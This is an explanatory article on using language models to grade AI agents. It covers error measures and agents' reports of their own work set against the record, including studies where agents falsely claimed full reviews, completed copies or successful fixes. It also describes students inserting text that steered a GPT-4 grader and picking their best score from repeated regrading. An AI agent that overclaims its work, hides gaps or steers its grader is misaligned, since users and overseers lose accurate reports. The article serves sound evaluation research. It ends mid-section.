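# AI systems as graders of other AI systems: reliability and manipulation

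## What an AI grader is and how its errors are counted

An AI grader is a language model that scores the work of another AI system. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge". *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model prompted to assign scores, rankings, labels or pairwise preferences according to stated criteria. The work being graded was at first a single chat answer, but now it is often the run of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The full record of a run (the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned) is called its trajectory.

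### One run, three graders

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to book a hotel room from 12 to 15 May. The agent finds the hotel but clicks 13 May in the calendar by mistake, books the room for 13 to 16 May, and tells the user that it is reserved for the requested dates.

Real agents make both mistakes. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, one agent filtered used cars by the model years 2001 to 2012 when the task said 2004 to 2012. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told its user that a travel booking was complete and added the flights to the user's calendar, but it had never verified the confirmation.

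A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the run. Here it would look up the booking in the hotel's database, compare the check-in date with 12 May, and fail the run. This requires access to the database and someone to write the comparison. If the program tests only that a new booking exists under the user's name, the run wrongly passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes another wrongful pass, a customer-service run that earned full reward although the agent had acted on the wrong reservation and never opened the right one. Programs can also wrongly fail a run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent asked to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool for given dates. The agent completed every step up to payment, then stopped because its developers had trained it not to enter payment details, and the standard success check counted the run as a failure.

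A person would probably open the confirmation page, see 13 May and fail the run. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), outside annotators graded 106 web runs and then saw an AI grader's reasoning. They changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct, such as a search for the cheapest used Porsche in which a cheaper listing was still visible in the results. The annotators may have made some of the changes because they deferred to a confident explanation, but the Porsche case was clearly an oversight.

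An AI grader's verdict depends on what it receives. If it gets only the request and the agent's last message, it has no evidence against the agent's claim of success and can at best guess whether the claim is true. In a stricter case from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a refund issued without the required eligibility check can produce, word for word, the same reply to the customer as a proper refund. If the grader gets the whole trajectory, it can find the wrong date in the click and on the confirmation page, but it may still miss it. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for a grader's failure to notice that an agent passed a wrong value to a tool.

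### The parts of an AI grader

An AI grader consists of a model, instructions, the evidence, an output format, and usually a rubric (the written list of criteria). Changing any of them makes a different grader. Rosset and colleagues compared their own system, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier graders of web agents, and the three have little in common beyond their purpose.

| | WebVoyager's grader | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
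|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
| Rubric | none | none | success criteria for each task |
| Screenshots | all, or the last 30 of a long run | the most relevant | the most relevant for each criterion |
| Action history | no | yes | yes |
| Agent's final answer | yes | no | yes |
| Output | pass or fail | pass or fail | process score, pass or fail, diagnosis of failures |

The grader's instructions define success. On the hotel run, the same model with the same evidence gives opposite verdicts when asked "Did the agent complete a booking?" and "Does the booking meet every condition in the request?" *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) isolates this effect by having one model judge the same trace and final screenshot under two success rules, then measuring how much one agent's reported advantage over another changes.

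A rubric for the hotel task might list the right hotel, check-in date and check-out date, and a completed reservation. Language models can write such rubrics, with mixed results. For a task to find a live music event and then the artists' songs on Spotify, an early version of the Universal Verifier added criteria for ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't asked for, and took points off runs that omitted them.

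Some graders return both a process score, which rates how well the agent worked, and an outcome verdict, which states whether the user got what they wanted. In Rosset and colleagues' scheme, an agent that finds the hotel sold out fails on outcome but loses no process points. An agent that gets the date wrong fails on outcome and also loses process points, because it could have avoided the error. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports both results for web tasks, including a hotel reservation with fixed dates, and shows another run that satisfied the process rubric but failed on outcome.

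*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes graders that score a single answer from graders that compare two, and notes that either kind can include a reference solution. For agents, a grader can likewise score one run or compare two runs of the same task. Comparison can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 50 agents make 1,225. Separate scores scale better, though Zheng and colleagues warn that they may shift more when the grading model changes. A grader can also check a list of criteria one by one, which shows where a run failed. The hotel run would pass on the hotel and fail on both dates, but a comparison could still rank it first if the other run was worse.

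### From chat answers to whole runs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues systematically tested an existing idea, using one language model to rate another. They collected answers from six chat models to 80 two-turn questions and gathered about 3,000 votes on which answer was better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often repeated claim that AI graders agree with people over 80% of the time comes from this study.

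The figure counts only votes in which neither side declared a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans on first-turn answers 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. The figure also measures agreement about preference, not correctness. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could misjudge answers to a problem that it solved when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was grading misled it. When the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

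Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, extended AI grading from answers to whole trajectories. They gave three coding agents 55 software tasks with 365 requirements in total, and had three experts grade every requirement and debate until they reached a consensus. Their AI grader was itself an agent that mapped the project's files, found and read those relevant to a requirement, retrieved passages from the trajectory, and then decided whether the requirement was met. It matched the consensus on about 90% of requirements, compared with about 70% for a plain language model. Most of the gain came from finding the right evidence. In tests on one of the coding agents, the deciding step alone matched the consensus on 65% of requirements, and adding the tools for mapping, reading and locating files raised that to 90%. *AJ-Bench* (2026) later compared the two designs on 155 tasks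 in search, data systems and graphical user interfaces, and the agent again performed better.

AI graders now have at least four uses. Benchmarks use them to score web agents, as *An Illusion of Progress?* does with WebJudge. Developers turn their verdicts into training rewards, as in *ParaAgent* (2026), where an AI grader provides the reward for the final answer. Safety evaluators use them to audit runs, and the data-leakage study used one to catch agents that claimed success without doing the task. AI graders also monitor agents after deployment, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) says the standard solution there is a language model that reads the trajectory.

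Cost and speed explain much of the spread of AI graders. Zhuge and colleagues' three human experts needed 86.5 hours, which comes to $1,297.50 at the paper's assumed rate of $15 an hour. The AI grader took just under two hours and cost $30.58. The real saving is probably larger, because $15 an hour is low for specialists. Thorough AI graders still cost money to run, though. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls on a typical run with 47 screenshots.

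The other reason is that many tasks have no state to check. A program can compare two dates, but it can't look up in a database whether a written comparison of five hotels covers what a traveller needs to know. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) sensibly recommends using code for every check that has a ground truth and a language model for what only a rubric can define. By that rule, a program should check the hotel dates wherever the evaluator can access the booking record.

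### Counting the errors

Counting a grader's errors requires human labels, which are reference verdicts by qualified people on a sample of runs. A false positive is a failed or rule-breaking run that the grader passes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical case in which a phone agent had to find the cheapest flight. The agent reached a results page with the right route and date but never identified the cheapest flight, and the AI graders passed it. A false negative is a sound run that the grader fails. In the same study, an agent changed a user's profile exactly as asked, but no screenshot showed the privacy switch turned on, and graders failed the run.

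Sensitivity is the share of truly good runs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad runs that it fails. Papers that treat a fault as the thing to detect, including Mohammadi's, swap the two names, so readers need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing figures.

Accuracy is the share of all runs on which grader and humans agree. It has a well-known weakness, which is that a grader can score high by luck or by habit when most runs deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

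kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. It equals the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose that humans pass 50 of 100 runs, and the grader agrees with them on 40 passes and 40 failures. The humans and the grader each pass half the runs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Now suppose that the humans fail 90 of 100 runs, and the grader fails all of them. Agreement is 0.9, but chance agreement is also 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

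| | Half the runs are good | 90 runs failed, grader fails all |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 | 0 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | 0 |

A grader can have higher accuracy than another and still be worthless. Zhuge and colleagues' experiment came close to this. The plain language model matched the human consensus on 84% of requirements for one of the three coding agents, its best result by far, but that agent met only 22% of its requirements, so a grader that failed every one would have scored 78%. Mohammadi found a starker case, in which a small model told to check each step flagged 297 of 300 runs with a planted fault and also all 100 clean runs. Its accuracy works out to 74% and its kappa to just below 0.

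Kappa changes with the proportion of good runs, even when the grader stays the same. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, kappa is 0.6 when half the runs are good and about 0.35 when a tenth are. This makes kappas from different benchmarks hard to compare. A kappa of 1 is also an unrealistic target, since Rosset and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.57 with each other when judging whether a web task had succeeded.

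A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a grader tends to make. When the same researchers replaced the model inside WebVoyager's grader with a stronger one, accuracy on their own test set rose only from 67% to 70%. But the share of bad runs it passed fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of good runs it failed rose from 24% to 44%. Someone filtering runs for training data might prefer the stronger model, but an agent's success rate measured with it would now be too low.

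One question about any AI grade is whether it is accurate, and on which cases, because an average can hide differences between cases. Cong and colleagues compared 17 models with human raters of news summaries and found that the models agreed moderately with the humans on quality but almost not at all on which judgments were difficult.

Another measure is whether the grade is consistent. KC tested a small model on pairs of English texts, one of them deliberately damaged. It picked the better text 82% of the time, but its verdict stayed the same for only 63% of pairs when the order of the texts was reversed. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate, as the model that flagged every clean run shows. DeShong and colleagues point out that several AI graders can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate if they share a bias.

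Finally, a grade may be less reliable when the graded agent gains from a wrong verdict. In the hotel example, the false message was a slip, and the agent had nothing to gain from it. If a pass brings a higher place on a leaderboard or a reward in training, messages that earn a pass become more likely, whether or not they are true, and error rates measured on agents without that incentive may no longer apply.

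## Agents' reports of their own work, checked against the record

Most agents end a run with a message about what they did and whether it worked. If these self-reports were accurate, nobody would need to build a grader. Some software already relies on them. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists about a dozen agent frameworks that use signals from the model to help decide whether a run continues or stops.

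### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do the work they report. They define an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The definition does not depend on whether the agent meant to deceive or on the quality of the finished work.

The OverclaimBench test suite has five scenarios. In each, the agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped the review. The collections are the code of a billing service (100 files), an infrastructure configuration (100), a payments service due for release (221), a set of mathematical proofs (240) and a software team's backlog (519). The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. They did not disable any tools or withhold any files, and every collection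 fits into the working memory of each proprietary model tested, so an agent could have read everything. Twelve models each did 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

A program measured what each agent had read. For every file, it identified the lines that appear in no other file in the collection. It counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a subagent (a helper to which the main agent hands part of the work). Listing a folder or naming a file was not enough.

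Even by this lenient measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Each run received one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | No file missed | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Admission | Files missed, gap disclosed | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Omission | Files missed, gap not mentioned | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
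| Explicit overclaim | Files missed, full review claimed | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report "misleading" if it fails to mention a gap in the review or falsely claims that the review was complete. Reports were misleading in 80.4% of the 774 incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports were false claims of a full review, which it made in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 54 others.

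The worst explicit overclaim came from a Claude Sonnet 5 run that opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. A GPT-5.6 Terra run accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of planted defects. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4%, so even a true claim of full coverage doesn't guarantee that the defects were found. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the misses came mainly from what the agents left unread, not from the false claim itself. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects than runs that overclaimed, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

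The lenient measure also misses some false claims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6 Sol run reported reading all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of their lines, and it still counts as a full review under this measure.

The program determines what the agent read, so the AI grader, Claude Opus 4.8, only has to classify what the agent reported. It receives the agent's final message, any saved report and the lists of touched and untouched files, and decides whether the text discloses the gap, omits it or claims full coverage. It can't misread the trajectory because it never sees it. The researchers had it grade each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 705. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, which don't affect the misleading rate because both verdicts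 count as misleading.

That establishes consistency, but Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Such a comparison would be useful because the grader is a Claude model and might favor other Claude models, one of which had the lowest misleading rate. The results could also be biased against Claude models, because the researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus.

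In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or forbade delegating work to subagents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 when delegation was forbidden to 195 of 600 when it was required. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Over all runs, the chance of receiving a misleading report still fell from 46% to about 31%, so delegation benefited the user overall.

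These percentages are not rates for agents' work in general. They come from only five scenarios, and the researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims.

### Claims of success

OverclaimBench compares reports with the agent's actions. Three other studies compare claims of success with an independent check of the result.

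Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents to copy a file to a named site in a live distributed storage service and confirm that it had arrived. A program outside the agent's session checked the site every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. Seven models made eight attempts each. The copy missed the deadline in 23 of 56 attempts, and the agents reported completion in 21 of those 23. When the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer, every copy missed the deadline, and the agents reported completion in 37 of 56 attempts.

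In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent did not fully solve 71 of them, but it claimed success on 64 of those. The other seven ended at the step limit or at a content filter, so the agent never reported a failure, although it had a command for doing so.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has agents control a simulated two-armed robot. To finish, an agent calls a function and reports success or failure, and a hidden program checks the physical outcome. The paper gives a detailed breakdown for three combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

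The table puts the three studies side by side. Some of its figures follow from the published counts by simple arithmetic.

| Task and agent | Runs that succeeded | Success claims that were true | Failed runs with a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy, seven models | 33 of 56 (59%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |
| File copy with added delay | 0 of 56 | 0 of 37 | 37 of 56 (66%) |
| Desktop tasks, Kumar and colleagues' agent | 290 of 361 (80%) | 267 of 331 (81%) | 64 of 71 (90%) |
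| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 55 of 75 (73%) | 54 of 57 (95%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 37 of 75 (49%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The desktop agent's success claims were true 81% of the time, but 80% of all its runs succeeded, so a user learns almost nothing from a claim. In the file-copy task without the delay, runs that the agent reported as complete were, if anything, slightly less likely to have succeeded than runs overall. GPT-6 Astra's claims on the robot tasks were informative, since 73% of all its runs succeeded, compared with 95% of those it claimed as successes. Kumar and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which solved 32.1% of the desktop tasks, and 44.9% of its success claims were true. Its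 claims were true less often than the stronger agent's but were more informative, because the chance of success was about 13 percentage points higher when it claimed success than it was overall, compared with about 1 point for the stronger agent.

The last column is harder to interpret for the robot tasks because many failed attempts hit a limit before the agent made any claim, including 18 of Claude Opus 5's 41 failed attempts in Claude Code. When Claude Opus 5 failed and did make a claim, it claimed success about half the time in each harness.

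In the file-copy study, the agent had checked the system at least once before 20 of the 21 false reports. In six of these cases it saw that nothing had arrived and reported completion anyway. In five it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully, and in four it mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. In the other five the copy did arrive, but after the deadline. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, describe the same pattern in terminal and office tasks, where many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished.

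Clearer instructions reduced the failures but did not make the reports reliable. Orzechowski and colleagues repeated the file-copy task and gave half of the agents the exact target, the success condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking. Missed deadlines fell from 23 of 56 without these instructions to 8 of 56 with them. Agents reported the task as complete in all 23 of the missed cases without the instructions and in six of the eight with them.

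Agents also misreport their progress during a run, and sometimes understate it. Wang and colleagues made customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, then compared the tags with the state of the environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in the middle, where they mostly named a stage they had already left. Three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, did much better in the middle, but after finishing they were right only 48 to 64% of the time, and every error described finished work as unfinished. Wording may explain some of these errors, since some tasks ended by handing the customer to a human, which a model could reasonably hesitate to call "completed".

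### Unfaithful reports in everyday coding

An agent can complete a task and still report its work falsely. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or do not support it, a broader definition than OverclaimBench's. In a sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one.

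The researchers classified 339 such claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted were wrong. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported an action, a count or a test result (13%), gave an unsupported explanation (12%), or credited work to the wrong place or version (8%). A few claims fit more than one category. Because the sample includes only errors that users noticed, it probably underrepresents those that are hard to see.

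Many unfaithful claims accompanied real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another correctly reported that the service was healthy but also said a fix was live, when the service was still running the old version. A grader that looks for signs of effort, or for passing tests, would accept both reports.

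Problems discovered afterwards take time to fix. After a challenge, users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve them, and the agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

Yang and colleagues also built an AI grader for reports, FaithDetector, which compares each claim with the trajectory, using their categories as a guide. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, when just asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. One author labeled the claims and a second verified the labels, so the detector may miss some of the same problems they do. It can also be too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, even though the command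 normally creates it.

### Does training cause overclaiming?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish their work. If the grader can't tell a real review from a claimed one, an agent can get the same score with far less work by only claiming to have done the review, and it may even score lower if it admits a gap. They also describe how false claims could arise even if the grader is never fooled. If the training tasks are so easy that agents always do what they report, training never separates doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appears only later, on tedious tasks.

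The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributes false claims by its model o3 to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues mention a related case in which a model trained to simulate environments learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from AI graders but not its accuracy.

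The research still lacks an experiment that changes the reward and measures the reports. Smyth and colleagues left that test out of their study, and Yang and colleagues treat the link between reward and reports as a hypothesis. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and compare their overclaims. The grader would check reports against tool calls for only one copy.

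Several findings also have simpler explanations. An agent that mistakes a folder's size for a file's size is misreading its evidence. A reward for looking finished doesn't explain why newer models call finished work unfinished. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their failed runs. Smyth and colleagues describe agents that restated a proof's faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The agents had apparently recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one they were given.

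Overclaiming therefore probably has more than one cause. The training explanation looks strongest for cases like the agent that opened one proof and claimed 240, because misreading a tool's output doesn't explain that claim.

### The case for self-reports

Self-reports take almost no effort to collect, and they can contain information that no outside check provides. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full, chosen by their risk to money and access rights, and had only searched the remaining 120 or so for certain faults. The tool calls show which files it opened, but not why it chose them.

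Admissions of failure also seem more reliable than claims of success. For the three combinations that Lyu and colleagues describe in detail, 40 of 42 failure claims were correct, compared with 120 of 147 success claims. This makes sense if agents gain from claiming success and lose by admitting failure. If so, the difference could shrink once developers start to reward admissions. The absence of an admission proves little, as Kumar and colleagues' agent shows.

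That agent's failed runs contained signs of trouble outside the final report. Its reasoning included phrases about changing approach or going in circles in 59 of the 71 failures, compared with 131 of the 290 successes, although failed runs were also longer and so had more room for such phrases. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then marked it as done. The same underlying model reported problems more readily when asked, in a separate step before the work began, whether each task was possible. It rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. Asking for a judgment separately may therefore work better than waiting for it in a closing message, though judging whether a task is possible differs from judging whether it is finished.

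Developers can also train honesty directly. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this doesn't prove that the training failed, but it evidently did not teach them to admit when they had skipped part of a task they could have completed.

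In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a method called "confessions". After its normal answer, the model writes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this statement only for honesty, and admitting a failure there does not lower the reward for the answer. This removes the incentive to hide a failure to protect the score.

Confessions would still have two weaknesses as a way to grade work. A model can only confess what it has noticed. In the file-copy study, a confession might have exposed the six agents that saw an empty site and reported success, but probably not the four that were looking at the wrong number. Training a model to confess also requires a grader to judge whether the confession is honest, and a grader without the record can't judge that any better than it can judge the original report.

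Any such training also has to avoid rewarding vagueness. If an agent loses points only for false claims, the safest report makes no claims at all. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by writing an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same piece of work, then checking that all three get the same task score but different reporting scores. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of feedback makes reports more accurate without making agents do less.

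### How much weight to give a claim

An agent's statement that it succeeded should not serve as the grade. Individual claims in its report can still be useful, depending on what can confirm them.

| Claim | What settles it | Weight without that check |
|---|---|---|
| An action, such as reading every file | Tool calls and their output | Very little, as the check is cheap |
| A count or a test result | The full output of the command | Little |
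| The location or version of the work | The repository, branch or running version | Little |
| A result, such as a copied file or a repaired bug | The state of the environment, under the conditions that the task sets | Depends on how often this agent's claims proved true on similar tasks |
| A cause or an explanation | A test that rules out other causes | A hypothesis |
| A doubt, or a reason for a choice | Often nothing outside the model | A lead to follow |
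| An admission of a gap or a failure | The same checks as for the opposite claim | Enough to withhold a pass and look again |

The trajectory shows whether an agent's claims about its actions are true, but it may not contain the evidence needed to check claims about results. Orzechowski and colleagues gave the file-copy trajectories to an AI grader that couldn't see the storage service. The grader accepted none of the 23 late copies, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 good ones. In a second task, deleting a file from every site, it accepted none of the 40 successful runs, mostly because it couldn't reach a verdict. A state check that runs until the deadline avoids both problems if it tests the right condition.

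An agent's admission that its work is unfinished is worth checking before a grader fails the work, because some newer models describe finished work as unfinished. The agent's stated reasons and doubts are more useful for deciding what to check than for raising or lowering the score.

Agents can make their reports easier to check by attaching evidence to each claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. They suggest that the agent should have reported the test it ran and added that it had not checked whether the plugin would start in the real program. A grader can verify the first part of such a report from the command's output, and the user can see from the second part which test to run next.

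## Who runs the grader: the submitter or the evaluator's server

If an agent's claim of success can't serve as its grade, someone has to run a grader. In submitter-run grading, the party being scored runs the grader and sends in the result, so the published score is still partly a self-report. In server-side grading, the evaluator runs the grader on its own machines, where neither the agent nor the submitter can access it.

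### From a run to a published score

Grading is one of several steps between a task and a published score, and whoever controls a step can change the score, sometimes without noticing. Epoch AI is a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models. Its guide *Why benchmarking is hard* sorts the choices behind a score into how to set up the benchmark and how to access the model, which includes choosing which company's servers supply the model's answers.

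| Step | What a submitter can change if in control | What an evaluator can change if in control |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the tests | Tune the agent to the tasks, or store answers in it | Write faulty tasks, or show them to some developers early |
| Running the agent | Time limits, machine, harness, model settings | The same, including a harness that suits some models badly |
| Running the grader | The grader's model and instructions, the number of gradings | The same, but for all entrants alike |
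| Choosing the attempt | Report the best of many | Report the best, the first or the average |
| Publishing | Leave out weak results and the settings | Leave out the settings |

Different parties can run different steps. A leaderboard might grade every entry on its own server but let submitters run their agents on their own machines, so the risk in the second row of the table remains.

### A course with 1,028 students

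In spring 2024, Hung-yi Lee taught an introduction to generative AI at National Taiwan University to 1,028 students, about 80% of them from electrical engineering and computer science. GPT-4 graded six of the ten assignments. Each "teaching assistant" was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions and criteria for one assignment (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, 2024). The model discussed the submission and ended with a mark in a fixed format, and a program extracted the mark.

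The teachers considered four arrangements, and at the end of the course they asked students how acceptable each would be.

| Can students try the grader? | Whose grading counts? | Students' view |
|---|---|---|
| No | The teachers' | Unacceptable to over half of the engineering and computer science students and 47% of the liberal arts students |
| Yes, at their own expense | The teachers' | Unacceptable to over 66% |
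| Yes, free up to a daily quota | The teachers' | Acceptable to about 74 to 78% |
| Yes, free up to a daily quota | The student's own, chosen freely | The most acceptable |

The teachers had students run the grader and counted those results, mainly to avoid disputes. GPT-4 made mistakes and could give the same text different marks. If the teachers' own runs had counted, students who had received higher marks in their trials would have complained, and human assistants would have had to deal with every complaint. Students who ran the grader themselves could run it again if they saw an error.

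MediaTek, which provided the platform, gave every student $0.50 of free use a day. Each grading cost 5 to 9 cents, so a student could have a two-week assignment graded about 80 times and hand in the best result. Of the 838 students who agreed to share their survey answers, about 150 wrote that the same work could get different marks, and one of them compared the grading to a slot machine.

Students also tried to manipulate the grader, and 47% of those surveyed admitted doing so on at least one assignment. The teachers hadn't forbidden it, because they thought the weaknesses of AI graders were worth learning about in such a course. The students generally added text to their submissions that was meant to steer the grader. The grader gave one such essay 94 out of 10 in all 20 gradings that the researchers ran.

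Other attempts worked only some of the time. One submission averaged 3.6 over 20 gradings, with marks between 0 and 10. The average and spread fit a submission that got full marks about a third of the time and almost nothing otherwise. At that rate, a single grading would probably have failed, but five would have produced at least one 10 almost 90% of the time, so free regrading made the trick nearly as useful as one that always worked.

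The researchers later gave GPT-4 the submissions, original gradings and criteria for one assignment and asked it to look for manipulation. It flagged about 44% of students, the same share that admitted trying it on that assignment. Chiang and colleagues conclude that manipulation is easy to detect afterwards, but the matching totals don't show that GPT-4 flagged the right students. It could have flagged some honest students and missed an equal number of dishonest ones.

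The teachers didn't change any marks because they hadn't told students about the check. They also worried that publishing the check's instructions would help students get past both graders. They strengthened the original grader's instructions for later assignments, but students reported that the last version was still easy to manipulate.

The graded parties here were human students in a course that allowed manipulation and attracted people interested in AI. Even within the course, 51% of engineering and computer science students tried manipulation, compared with 27% of liberal arts students. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. The case is good evidence of what happens when the graded party controls the grader and picks the result, but not of how easily a current model can be misled.

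### The arithmetic of regrading

Even an honest student gains from regrading. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10, and each grading has a 5% chance of giving it an undeserved 10. The chance that 80 independent gradings all avoid this error is 0.95^80, or under 2%, so the chance of at least one 10 is:

1 − 0.95^80 ≈ 98%

| Arrangement | Chance of a final mark of 10 | Expected final mark |
|---|---|---|
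| One server-side grading | 5% | 6.2 |
| Average of five server-side gradings | About 1 in 3 million | 6.2 |
| Best of 80 gradings, chosen by the student | 98% | 9.9 |

Averaging doesn't lower the expected mark, because it spreads the grader's errors over all essays instead of removing them. But a single stray 10 now raises the mark only from 6 to 6.8. The median of five gradings would be stricter still, reaching 10 about once in 860 essays.

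These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If something in the essay causes the error, as with the essay that got 94 every time, all five gradings will contain the same error.

Chiang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from several gradings when the teachers run the grader, and allowing fewer gradings when the students do. With five gradings instead of 80, the student's chance of getting an undeserved 10 would fall from 98% to 23%. The teachers could also have removed most of the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next word. They didn't, because about half of the students had seen replies that broke the required format, and a grader without randomness would have kept returning the same unusable reply.

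Agents also vary from run to run, so their developers can make the same kind of choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. A model's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected. A developer who repeats the whole benchmark and reports the best result can therefore gain a few points without improving the agent.

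This doesn't require bad intentions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most reported scores were above the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. The developers may simply have reported results from the prompt that worked best during development.

### What submitters changed on Terminal-Bench

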